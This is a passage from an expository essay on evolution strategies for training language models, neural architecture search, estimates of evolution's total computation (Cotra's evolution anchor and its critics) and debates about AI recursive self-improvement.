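This calculation depends on three assumptions. The error must change almost linearly over the distance of a perturbation. The trials must use the same examples as the gradient, with no other noise in the scores. And the problem must have no low-dimensional structure, meaning that all billion directions matter about equally. The third assumption is badly wrong for some uses of large networks.

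### Video games and walking robots

In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies to train networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Nobody can calculate a slope through the rules of a video game, so the usual reinforcement-learning methods also estimate it from random trials, but they vary the actions instead of the weights. The noise in their estimates grows with the number of actions in a game, while the noise with evolution strategies doesn't depend on how long the game lasts.

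Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with A3C, a leading method at the time, on 51 games. Evolution strategies did better on 23 and worse on 28. They used a billion frames of play per game against A3C's 320 million, but each frame took less computation because there was no backward pass, so total computation was about equal. On harder robot tasks, such as walking in two dimensions, evolution strategies needed up to eight times as much experience as a gradient-based method, though they needed less on some easy tasks.

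The method's main advantage was that many computers could share the work. If every machine can regenerate the others' random perturbations, the machines need to exchange only their scores. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

These results don't refute the formula, because the competing methods had no exact gradient either, but they raise a doubt about *d*. Larger networks played Atari slightly better than smaller ones, although they had more weights to search. Salimans and colleagues argued that the difficulty depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, not on the number of weights. For example, if the delivery model received each of its inputs twice, it would have four weights instead of two, but learning to predict deliveries would be no harder.

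### Thirty trials and billions of weights

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, with only 30 trials per step. (They are a different group from the Qiu and colleagues who added gates to attention.) Researchers had long assumed that evolution strategies could not cope with language models. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950.

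| Model | Before | Best reinforcement-learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

All methods tested the same total number of answers, and the reinforcement-learning methods used gradients. For 7 billion weights and 30 trials, the formula gives an alignment of about 0.00007. A developer who trusted the worst-case calculation would have expected no visible progress.

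The advantage of evolution strategies over reinforcement learning may not be general. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a newer model with 4 billion weights. Evolution strategies reached 75.1 per cent accuracy on Countdown after 100 steps, against 74.5 for GRPO. The two were also close on mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. These similar results are still surprising, because evolution strategies search almost at right angles to the gradient.

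#### Progress when every variant is worse

Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, again trying 30 variants per step. For much of the training, all 30 did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

Suppose the current model scores 60 and three variants score 52, 50 and 48. A search that keeps only the best model would reject all three and stop. Evolution strategies compare the variants with their average score of 50, then move the model slightly towards the first and away from the third. This works because the random changes that produce the variants, each a list of billions of numbers, are all nearly the same size. The surface's curvature therefore lowers each variant's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences are mostly due to the slope.

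Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model toward only the best of the 30 variants, by the length of a normal step. The model improved, but less than when they averaged over all 30. Smaller perturbations produced some variants that were better than the original, but training went more slowly because noise hid the differences between variants. The version of the method that works on large models isn't evolution-like search in the sense of premise 3, because the best results came from averaging variants, none of which was worth keeping on its own.

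#### Why so few trials are enough

Qiu and colleagues suggested that language models might have a low intrinsic dimension, but did not test this. To see how it could help, suppose the error of a network with a billion weights curves in only 100 directions and is flat in all the others. Moving sideways in a flat direction then leaves the error unchanged, so only about 100 directions count in the formula for the gain. With 30 trials, the gain from a step is 30/(30 + 100), or about 23 per cent of the gain from an exact gradient step. The alignment with the slope is still only 0.00017, but in this case it is a poor measure of progress.

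Hoy and colleagues provide evidence that something like this happens. If nearly all movement is random drift in directions that don't matter, a model should travel a distance of √(α²*dT*/*n*), where α is the step size, *d* is the number of weights, *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of trials. With their settings of α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 trials, this predicts a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO changed the same model by only 1.00 and 1.84 over the same tasks, so about 99 per cent of the distance seems to have been unnecessary.

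The drift wasn't completely harmless. Over four tasks in a row, the model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with evolution strategies, but rose to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Drift in directions that don't affect performance on Countdown can evidently still affect general knowledge.

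*Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the drift as a serious defect. It argues that differences in score between variants don't show that the search has found a good direction, and it recommends searching in a small space built from directions already known to lower the error. That may well be a better method, but its advantage comes from information that blind search lacks.

Some models may need fewer than 30 trials. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute many failures with fewer trials to how researchers rescale the scores. With two trials, the usual rescaling turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, so a lead of one correct answer has as much effect as a lead of a hundred. Without rescaling, two trials per step were enough to improve capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on school mathematics and on sorting questions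 by type, though Cho and Han don't claim that two will always be enough.

### Training from scratch

In all these experiments, gradient descent had already trained the language model, so random search only had to adjust abilities that the model had or nearly had. This is much easier than creating new abilities, which is what premise 4 is about.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from random weights using EGGROLL, a method that greatly reduces the computation each trial needs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary perturbation needs a random number for each. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, so it needs only 8,192 random numbers. For networks with a billion weights and many trials per step,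 this made training about a hundred times faster.

Their small model used only whole-number arithmetic, which is awkward for gradient descent. They trained it with 2 to 1,048,576 trials per step. With the most trials, its error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step. With two trials, it did much worse. The run with the most trials took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the gradient descent run. The comparison doesn't show that random search learns more from the same text, because the two networks also differed in architecture and number format, and the second was trained with a very plain form of gradient descent.

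A factor of 180 is far below the worst case of hundreds of millions, though this model had far fewer than a billion weights. Nobody has shown how the factor would grow for a model of commercial size. Developers who have a usable gradient would very likely waste computation by training from scratch without it.

Sarkar and colleagues had more practical success with fine-tuning. They trained a model of 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. The usual methods would have needed more memory than the researchers had. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 7 to 33 per cent, but its score on another competition rose only from 11 to 13 per cent.

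People have since improved the method by understanding its mathematics. The released version of EGGROLL tests every perturbation together with its exact opposite. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that testing each perturbation once and comparing its result with the average of the others would almost halve the squared error of the estimate for the same number of tests, and they measured a reduction of 49 to 50 per cent. After 29 hours of training, a model with 14 billion weights scored 52.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems with this change and 44.7 per cent without it.

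### Searching for an architecture

Gradient descent adjusts the weights inside a fixed architecture. It can't be used directly to choose between 20 layers and 21, because a network can't have 20.01 layers, so there is no slope to follow. Premise 3 is therefore most likely to hold for the choice of architecture.

In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. One network generated descriptions of other networks, a program trained each candidate by gradient descent, and the candidate's accuracy served as the first network's reward. They used 800 GPUs at a time and trained 12,800 candidates. On a standard set of small photographs, the best design had an error of 3.65 per cent, 0.09 percentage points lower than that of a comparable network designed by people. The gain in predicting text was larger, with perplexity falling from the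 previous best of 66.0 to 62.4.

Esteban Real and colleagues, also at Google, used evolution-like search in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019). They repeatedly picked a good architecture, changed it slightly at random, trained the result, and discarded the oldest architecture. The search took 450 GPUs about a week. It found good designs faster than reinforcement learning, ended at about the same accuracy, and produced a network that set a record on ImageNet.

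Evolution-like search produced better networks, at a price a large company could pay. But in the same year, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that choosing architectures at random did about as well as leading search methods on two standard tests. Their random search also saved computation by letting all the candidates share one set of weights.

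Random choice would be hopeless for setting a billion weights, but it worked in early architecture search because people had made good designs common by allowing only building blocks they already knew worked well. If 1 in 100 of the allowed designs is good enough, 300 random tries have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, however many choices make up a design. Much of the guidance therefore came from the people who drew up the list of options, and that list also limited what the search could discover.

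*DARTS*, by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, then applied gradient descent to this problem too. It starts with a network that blends all the options at each point, such as 30 per cent of one operation and 70 per cent of another. The network's error changes smoothly with these percentages, so gradient descent can adjust them, and the developer then keeps the strongest options. A search took a few GPU-days, compared with about 3,150 for Real and colleagues. The earlier lack of a gradient was partly a result of how people had set up the problem.

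### Evolution or learning within a lifetime

In architecture search, an outer process chooses a network's design and an inner process trains the network. Similarly, evolution changes genomes over generations, and each animal learns during its life. Researchers disagree about whether evolution or learning within a lifetime is the better comparison for training a neural network.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour is innate. Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, before they could have learned these skills from much experience. On this view, a network that starts from random weights has to learn in training much of what an animal inherits. Consistent with this view, the language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, around ten thousand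 times as many words as a child hears by the age of 13.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that the genome is like the code programmers write, and that training is like learning within a lifetime. The human genome holds about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome therefore can't list the strength of each connection, just as a training program doesn't list a network's weights. If Byrnes is right, programmers take the place of evolution, and they don't have to rely on random mutation.

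Quintin Pope, another researcher, pointed out in 2023 that evolution can influence what a brain learns only indirectly, by changing the genome that builds it, while gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. He was arguing against people who use human evolution to predict that AI systems' abilities will suddenly outrun their developers' control, but the distinction also matters here. A mutation has to be tested over a whole life before selection can favour it, whereas gradient descent corrects every weight after each batch of text.

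Evolution-like search, though slower, can reward things that gradient descent misses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes two animals that leave their food to flee from a threat. One remembers where the food is and returns later, while the other loses it. A reward for fleeing would treat them alike, but evolution favours the first because it acts on whole patterns of life. The paper uses this comparison to explain why it trains a model to judge what it knows using evolution strategies. The score in that training depends on how two separate answers fit together.

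Training a neural network resembles evolution in that the network starts with little and needs a lot of data, but it resembles learning within a lifetime in how it makes each change. How much computation a search takes depends on how it makes changes, so Byrnes and Pope have the stronger argument on this question. Zador's point still matters for how much the network has to learn. If animals inherit most of their competence, a developer has to supply that competence through the architecture, the training data or a great deal of computation, but his argument doesn't imply that she has to use random mutation.

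## How much computation evolution used

If gradient descent and guided search both stopped helping before networks reached human level, developers would have only evolution-like search left. According to premise 4, they would never have enough computation for it. Evolution produced human intelligence, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computation that took.

### The evolution anchor

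The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed for training with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists her medians, the smallest of which is 10^27 FLOP, for what one human brain computes in a lifetime. The evolution anchor is the largest because it counts everything all nervous systems have ever computed.

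She multiplied three rough numbers.

1. **Time.** The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.
2. **Animals.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of tiny worms, are alive at any moment. She took 10^21 as the typical number of animals.
3. **Computation per animal.** She assumed that a nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP per second.

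The last two give 10^25 FLOP per second for all the animals together, and 10^16 seconds at that rate gives 10^41 FLOP.

Worms are so numerous that their computation can stand in for that of all animals. Cotra took the human population to be about 7 billion, which at 10^15 FLOP per second each gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' total. Humans were also absent for nearly all of evolutionary history, while the number of worms probably stayed about the same.

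The third number is the least certain. Chiang's worm, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 operations per second for each neuron. Her figure for people works out to about 12,000. Human neurons have many more connections, so some difference is reasonable, but nobody knows how large it should be. Even for the human brain, published estimates range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

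Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had made a similar calculation in 2012, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Cotra's estimate is near the bottom of this range.

### Simulating the world as well

Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings in which brains evolved. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that computing how a neuron fires also requires computing what the animal senses. Similarly, a program that plays Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. He thinks including the surroundings could add many orders of magnitude to the total, but he doesn't know how many, because it isn't clear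 how detailed a world has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt estimate the computation his examples would require in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41. However, neither system could simulate an environment for 10^21 worms to move through.

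If animals' brains take 10^25 FLOP per second, using another 4 × 10^24 to simulate their surroundings would raise the total by only 40 per cent. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, this would give every square of 10 metres by 10 metres 8 × 10^11 FLOP per second, roughly what a graphics card can do. That seems ample for animals the size of a dog, but divided among the worms it comes to only 4,000 FLOP per second each. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP per second, equivalent to a modest graphics card, would raise the total over evolutionary history to 10^48 FLOP.

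The size of the correction therefore depends mostly on whether the worms need a detailed world. Defenders of Cotra's estimate have replied that evolution-like search might consist of playing fairly simple games for a very long time. Cotra herself thought that the environment would probably take less computation than the brains, since running a program that plays a video game takes about as much computation as running the game. Her guess is reasonable for a game, but the comparison is weaker evidence about a whole living world. Simulations may also become more efficient more slowly than networks do, in which case the environment's share of the computation would grow.

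Simulating every molecule gives a much larger figure. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* assumes one FLOP per second for each atom, 10^28 atoms for each of 10^10 people, and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one FLOP per atom is probably much too low. However, a search for intelligence probably wouldn't need to simulate details such as the atoms in an animal's liver.

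Jennifer Lin, another critic, would also count the computation needed to simulate bodies and search through possible brain designs, according to a summary of her review. Evolution could change how a brain is wired and how that wiring changes over a lifetime, so it had far more designs to explore than designers of today's networks consider. She doesn't estimate how much computation this would add.

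### Counting energy instead of neurons

Ege Erdil started from energy to avoid guessing about neurons. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the energy the Earth absorbs could power about 10^47 erasures a year.

Erdil then reduced this number in four steps:

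- Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Evolution used only a hundredth to a thousandth of the Earth's energy.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times as hot as Erdil's starting temperature.

Together these bring the figure down to about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body, on the grounds that people get more computation out of a joule than the average patch of sunlit ground does. They report an upper bound of 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate, and 6 × 10^40 if they use the efficiency of the brain alone. (Their table of results has 1.67 × 10^40 for the first figure.)

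The lower bound is hard to reproduce. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 joules a second. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second, that is 10^−13 joules per FLOP. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for 4 × 10^46 FLOP, which is about two million times the bound they report. Their written explanation doesn't include a step that would reduce the figure by that much. They did the work in two months, at ten hours a week, and published it as a draft, so their figure should be treated as weak confirmation of Cotra's.

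An energy bound also covers only what happened on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so developers can't use the bound to determine how much energy simulating Earth would take.

### Luck

Cotra's number is for a search that succeeded, so it may be well below the computation such a search usually needs. People can ask how intelligence evolved only on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is weak evidence of how often such searches succeed. Similarly, if we asked only lottery winners how many tickets they bought, we would badly underestimate how many it usually takes to win.

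This selection effect could be enormous. In the median scenario of the economist Robin Hanson's model, a civilisation that expands across space arises on about one planet in 10^20. If so, a developer who repeated the Earth's history once would almost certainly fail. Repeating it on 10^20 simulated planets would take 10^61 FLOP.

Erdil's correction is much smaller, because letting one planet run for longer is a better use of computation than starting many new ones. In Hanson's model, intelligence requires several hard steps that have to happen in order, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Doubling the time doubles the chance of success if there is one hard step, and quadruples it if there are two. With *N* steps, the chance grows as the time to the power *N* while it is small. Raising a chance of 10^−20 to near even odds therefore takes roughly 10^(20/*N*)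 times as long.

| Hard steps | Extra time needed | Evolution anchor becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,200 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 46 times | 5 × 10^42 |

Hanson estimates about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor at 10^47 or below.

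It may also be zero. The model implies that on the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average. For Earth, this would put the last one about 300 million years ago. Erdil argues that the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, which is too quick for a hard step. If so, the part of the search that turned apes into people wasn't especially lucky. Developers also wouldn't have to repeat any hard step that came before neurons, such as the origin of life.

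All of this depends on a model of alien civilisations, which nobody has observed. Animals provide more direct evidence, which Shulman and Bostrom also used. Crows and octopuses solve quite difficult problems, though their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. The selection effect doesn't explain their intelligence, because we would exist whether or not they had become clever. But neither reached human level, so the evolution from their level to ours could still have been unlikely.

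### Waste

Evolution was also an inefficient way to produce intelligence. It selected for reproduction, and animals can reproduce successfully without being clever, as nematodes do. A developer can select for intelligence directly and skip the long periods in which nothing relevant to it changed.

Evolution's tests were also slow. A human brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second for 25 years does about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla's training took. That lifetime provides very little information for natural selection, mainly how many surviving children the person had, while gradient descent computes a slope for every weight at each step.

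Animals that were nothing like us also account for most of the 10^41 FLOP. Suppose that over the last 3 million years an average of 100,000 of our ancestors and their close relatives were alive at any time, each with a brain that did 10^15 FLOP per second. Together their brains would have done about 10^34 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Cotra's figure. A developer would need something like an ape's brain to start from, but she wouldn't have to repeat the computation done by the brains of worms.

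This potential reduction of seven orders of magnitude is about as large as the worst correction for luck that Erdil considered likely, but both figures are too imprecise to assume that they cancel out. Waste probably matters more than luck in practice because developers can reduce it by choosing what to reward, stopping unpromising runs early and starting with a network that already works.

### The gap to present training runs

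As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used to train an AI system was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. The animals in Cotra's calculation perform that much computation in 50 seconds. Her estimate for evolution as a whole, 10^41 FLOP, is about 2 × 10^14 times as large as the Grok 4 figure.

If training computation grew fivefold every year, it would close this gap in about 20 years (log(2 × 10^14) / log 5), but growth is unlikely to continue at that rate for so long.

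Money is one limit on the computation used for training. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today. The world produces roughly $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so spending could grow 100,000-fold at most. Cheaper computation would have to supply the remaining factor of 2 billion, which would take about 62 years if the price of computation halved every two years.

Energy is a harder limit. Leading AI chips in the early 2020s did roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years. Even a computer that used only Landauer's minimum energy for each bit it erased, at ordinary temperatures and with 100 erasures per FLOP, would need about 3 × 10^22 joules, or about 50 years of humanity's present energy use. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less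 energy, but no large computer works that way.

So premise 4 is plausible if it means that nobody will soon repeat evolution's computation in full. The energy needed would be much easier to supply if Cotra's estimate is a million times too high, but the premise would be even more plausible if the estimate is too low.

### A ceiling or a price

Cotra meant her number as an upper bound. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and she assumed that the architectures and training methods people design will be at least about as efficient. If so, people should need no more computation than evolution used, and may need far less. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent in her forecast.

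The number is a ceiling on the computation needed, but sceptics who use premise 4 treat it as the amount developers must use. Another method may need less. Large corrections for environments or luck could raise the ceiling to 10^47 or 10^60, which would make Cotra's guarantee less useful but wouldn't increase the computation that gradient descent needs.

Even as a ceiling, the number may be useless for forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues in the imaginary dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that people who invent programs use computation so differently from evolution that the comparison fails. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He rejects an evolutionary estimate of 10^43 FLOP for the same reason, however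 carefully it was calculated.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered for it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He agreed that 10^43 would be a poor best guess, but he couldn't see how it was irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He thought AI had steadily improved as it used more computation, and he would take a comparison based on power seriously too if AI had improved in the same way as it used more power and there were no better measure.

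Their disagreement is partly about whether a very high ceiling can change anyone's forecast. Suppose someone is sure that human-level AI will take between 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, and knows nothing else. She might spread her probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude, giving 5 per cent to each. If the ceiling were 10^63, each would get only 2.5 per cent, so the next tenfold increase in computation would seem half as likely to produce human-level AI. The ceiling matters here only because she spread her probability evenly. Yudkowsky argues that evolution gives no reason to do that for a completely different method, and he seems right. Anyone with better evidence about what networks can do should use that instead.

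Karnofsky uses the number more modestly. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by blind trial and error, and that a lack of training data and suitable tasks may hold them back even when computation is plentiful. But he is impressed by Cotra's projection that by 2100 people will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history combined. He would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, and puts the chance that it will at about two in three. The energy calculation makes the projection look optimistic, since even near-perfect computers would need decades' worth of the world's present energy use. His broader argument, that people will have time to find methods that need less computation, doesn't depend on reaching 10^41.

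Yudkowsky also thought that a ceiling based on an existing kind of network would fail if that kind of network couldn't reach human level at all. He mostly expected the design of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities, however much computation it received. Later language models have gone much further, but developers also changed how they trained them, so this progress doesn't clearly refute his prediction. His doubt applies less to the evolution anchor because evolution did reach human level, though it may have needed luck.

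Neither Yudkowsky's position nor Karnofsky's supports the sceptics. If Yudkowsky is right, we can't infer how much computation engineers will need from how much evolution used, so evolution's total is no evidence that they will need too much. Karnofsky's view implies that engineers will need no more than evolution did, and probably less.

Existing systems suggest that many useful abilities require far less computation than the evolutionary upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about two seconds' worth of the computation in Cotra's estimate for animal history. They remark that someone who took this conversion literally would expect such a system to do only about as much as all nematodes do in two seconds. But GPT-4 could write essays and working computer programs. It learned from text that people had already written, an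 advantage evolution didn't have, but developers have that text too.

Cotra's overall forecast now looks too slow. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), her report correctly anticipated the AI boom, but its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, and most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. These newer forecasts may prove wrong, but they don't assume that anyone will ever have the computing power to repeat evolution.

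## Whether AI systems can improve networks they do not understand

In guided search, someone proposes changes that seem likely to work, and increasingly AI systems do this. Sceptics doubt that this can go very far, because a network's weights are as opaque to the network as they are to its developers. An AI system could improve AI in two ways, and opacity affects them very differently. A seed AI would read its own program, find what was wrong and rewrite it. An AI system working as a researcher would change the training code, run experiments and train a successor, as people in laboratories do now.

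### A program that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky described self-rewriting in two essays in 2008. If an AI writes a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories, it can install the new version and begin its next task with a better memory. He compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond. An AI that starts at level 1 reaches 7 after five years if its programmers add 0.1 every month, but about 300 if it adds a tenth of its current level every month. Yudkowsky thought such a process would probably either fizzle out or explode, because anything in between requires returns that diminish at just the right rate.

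This suits a program written by people, because its memory algorithm has a known location and a sensible name. A language model has no such routine to replace, so sceptics on LessWrong thought a seed AI made of weights would have little to work with. One of them added that even with good interpretability tools, a network would be much harder to improve than well-written software. In 2022, Soares and Bensinger were already defending the attention given to recursive self-improvement, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, against critics who saw that attention as a sign of poor reasoning.

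*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post that consists mostly of output from Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes the stronger claim that a system can't study itself, and says that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems express the same limit. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove every truth about itself. This doesn't prevent a program from holding a complete copy of its own code or finding where that code wastes time. Similarly, a person can notice that she often drops minus signs even if she can't prove that her reasoning is sound.

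A commenter in *What are the arguments for against FOOM* suggested that a language model able to alter its own nodes and expect an improvement would already be close to superintelligent. That may be true of edits based on an understanding of how the network works. So far, people who understand part of a network have been able to change a fact or a topic in it, but not to make the network generally more capable.

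A model can change its own weights much more easily, though, by writing training examples and running gradient descent on them, which doesn't require anyone, including the model, to know what any weight stands for. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SEAL that does this. The model generates study material, trains on it, and then takes a test. Its score serves as a reward for writing more useful material next time.

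*AI self-improvement is possible* lists five ways for one part of an AI system to manage a network. It can change the weights directly, adjust settings such as the learning rate, reroute connections, choose what the network should learn from, or give it tools such as a database. The post argues that people already do some of this to themselves. For example, someone learning a new game may start by pretending it's one she knows, or may decide that a bad result was a fluke and learn less from it.

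The post also tries to explain human intelligence this way. Humans take longer to grow up than any other animal. The author rules out body growth as the reason, since horses reach full size sooner, and also deeper networks, since human reaction times are like those of other animals our size. He or she concludes that children's brains spend the time improving themselves. This argument depends on ruling out every other explanation, and a commenter offered another one. A baby whose brain had developed further in the womb would have a head too large for a safe birth, so more of the brain's growth has to happen after birth.

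Everyday examples are better evidence that a system can improve a network it does not understand. People cannot read the strengths of their own synapses, but they improve their abilities by choosing what to practise. These improvements have limits, and practice has not made anyone superintelligent.

### The cost of a successor

*FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm* argues that training is another obstacle to rapid self-improvement. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast, perhaps within hours.) Even if GPT-4 could design a better architecture, somebody would have to train the new network from scratch, which takes a lot of time, data and hardware. If a training run takes three months, there can be only four generations a year, however clever each one is. The post concludes that many generations within a day are unlikely.

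One commenter replied that this is a one-time burden, because an AI better than people at AI design would design successors that were easier to improve. It isn't clear that such designs exist. As another comment pointed out, evolution hasn't found a way to make a human mind develop much faster or with far fewer resources.

A second, more persuasive reply is that a model as able as a human researcher could speed up research without being redesigned, because on specialised hardware it could think tens or hundreds of times faster than a person. Developers can also improve the software around a network without retraining it. A comment in *LLMs may find it hard to FOOM* compares a language model's output to a person's first thought, which people improve by questioning themselves when the answer matters. Software can make a model question its own output in the same way.

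Some sceptics add that hard problems need a minimum amount of computation that no redesign can reduce. *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning* replies that improvements by a constant factor may still bring large gains before the world runs out of computing power. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes *n*² steps, and no algorithm can lower the exponent. A program that uses a hundredth of the computation for each step can still solve problems ten times as large with the same total computation.

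The retraining argument is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could happen in an afternoon. It gives little support to premise 5, because four generations a year would still make forty in a decade.

### Why the compiler stops

Ted Chiang describes a compiler that gets faster only the first time it compiles itself. Suppose a programmer writes the source code for a new compiler that produces faster programs than the old one.

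1. The old compiler translates the new source code. The result follows the new rules but runs slowly, and it takes 10 minutes to compile its own source code.
2. This slow copy translates the source code again. The result follows the same rules but runs faster, and it takes 6 minutes.
3. The fast copy translates the source code once more and produces an identical program, which also takes 6 minutes.

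The process stops there because the third step brings in no information that the second step lacked.

Some AI systems stall for a similar reason. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews methods in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. The gains from one well-known method level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning, and their revisions can make the answers worse. Training each generation of models on the previous one's output can also degrade them, as rare kinds of text gradually disappear.

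The example no longer applies once something outside the loop checks the results. A program could rewrite the compiler's source code, time each version and keep the fastest. The 6 minutes might fall to 5.5 and then to 5.2. The gains would probably shrink, but they needn't stop after the first, because each timing provides information that wasn't in the source code.

### Proof and tests

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, has the strictest possible check. It changes itself only when it has proved that the change will help. One part of the program works on ordinary problems while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial state, its environment and the rewards it receives. The machine is looking for a proof that

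(expected future reward if it rewrites itself now) > (expected future reward if it keeps searching).

Suppose the machine earns 10 points a day and has 100 days left. A rewrite would take two days and raise its earnings to 12 points a day. It would then earn 98 × 12 = 1,176 points, compared with 1,000 if it never changed. The machine must also prove that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search, because it might find a better one. A rewrite that passes this test is therefore the best choice available at that moment, provided the axioms are true.

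The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to prove that the new program will earn 12 points a day. For a large neural network, the proof would have to derive from the axioms how a change to the weights affects behaviour in new situations, and nobody can do that. The Gödel machine is therefore the purest case of engineering by mechanism, and premise 2 is true of it by construction. Zhang and colleagues observe that practical systems now use statistical estimates or tests instead of such proofs.

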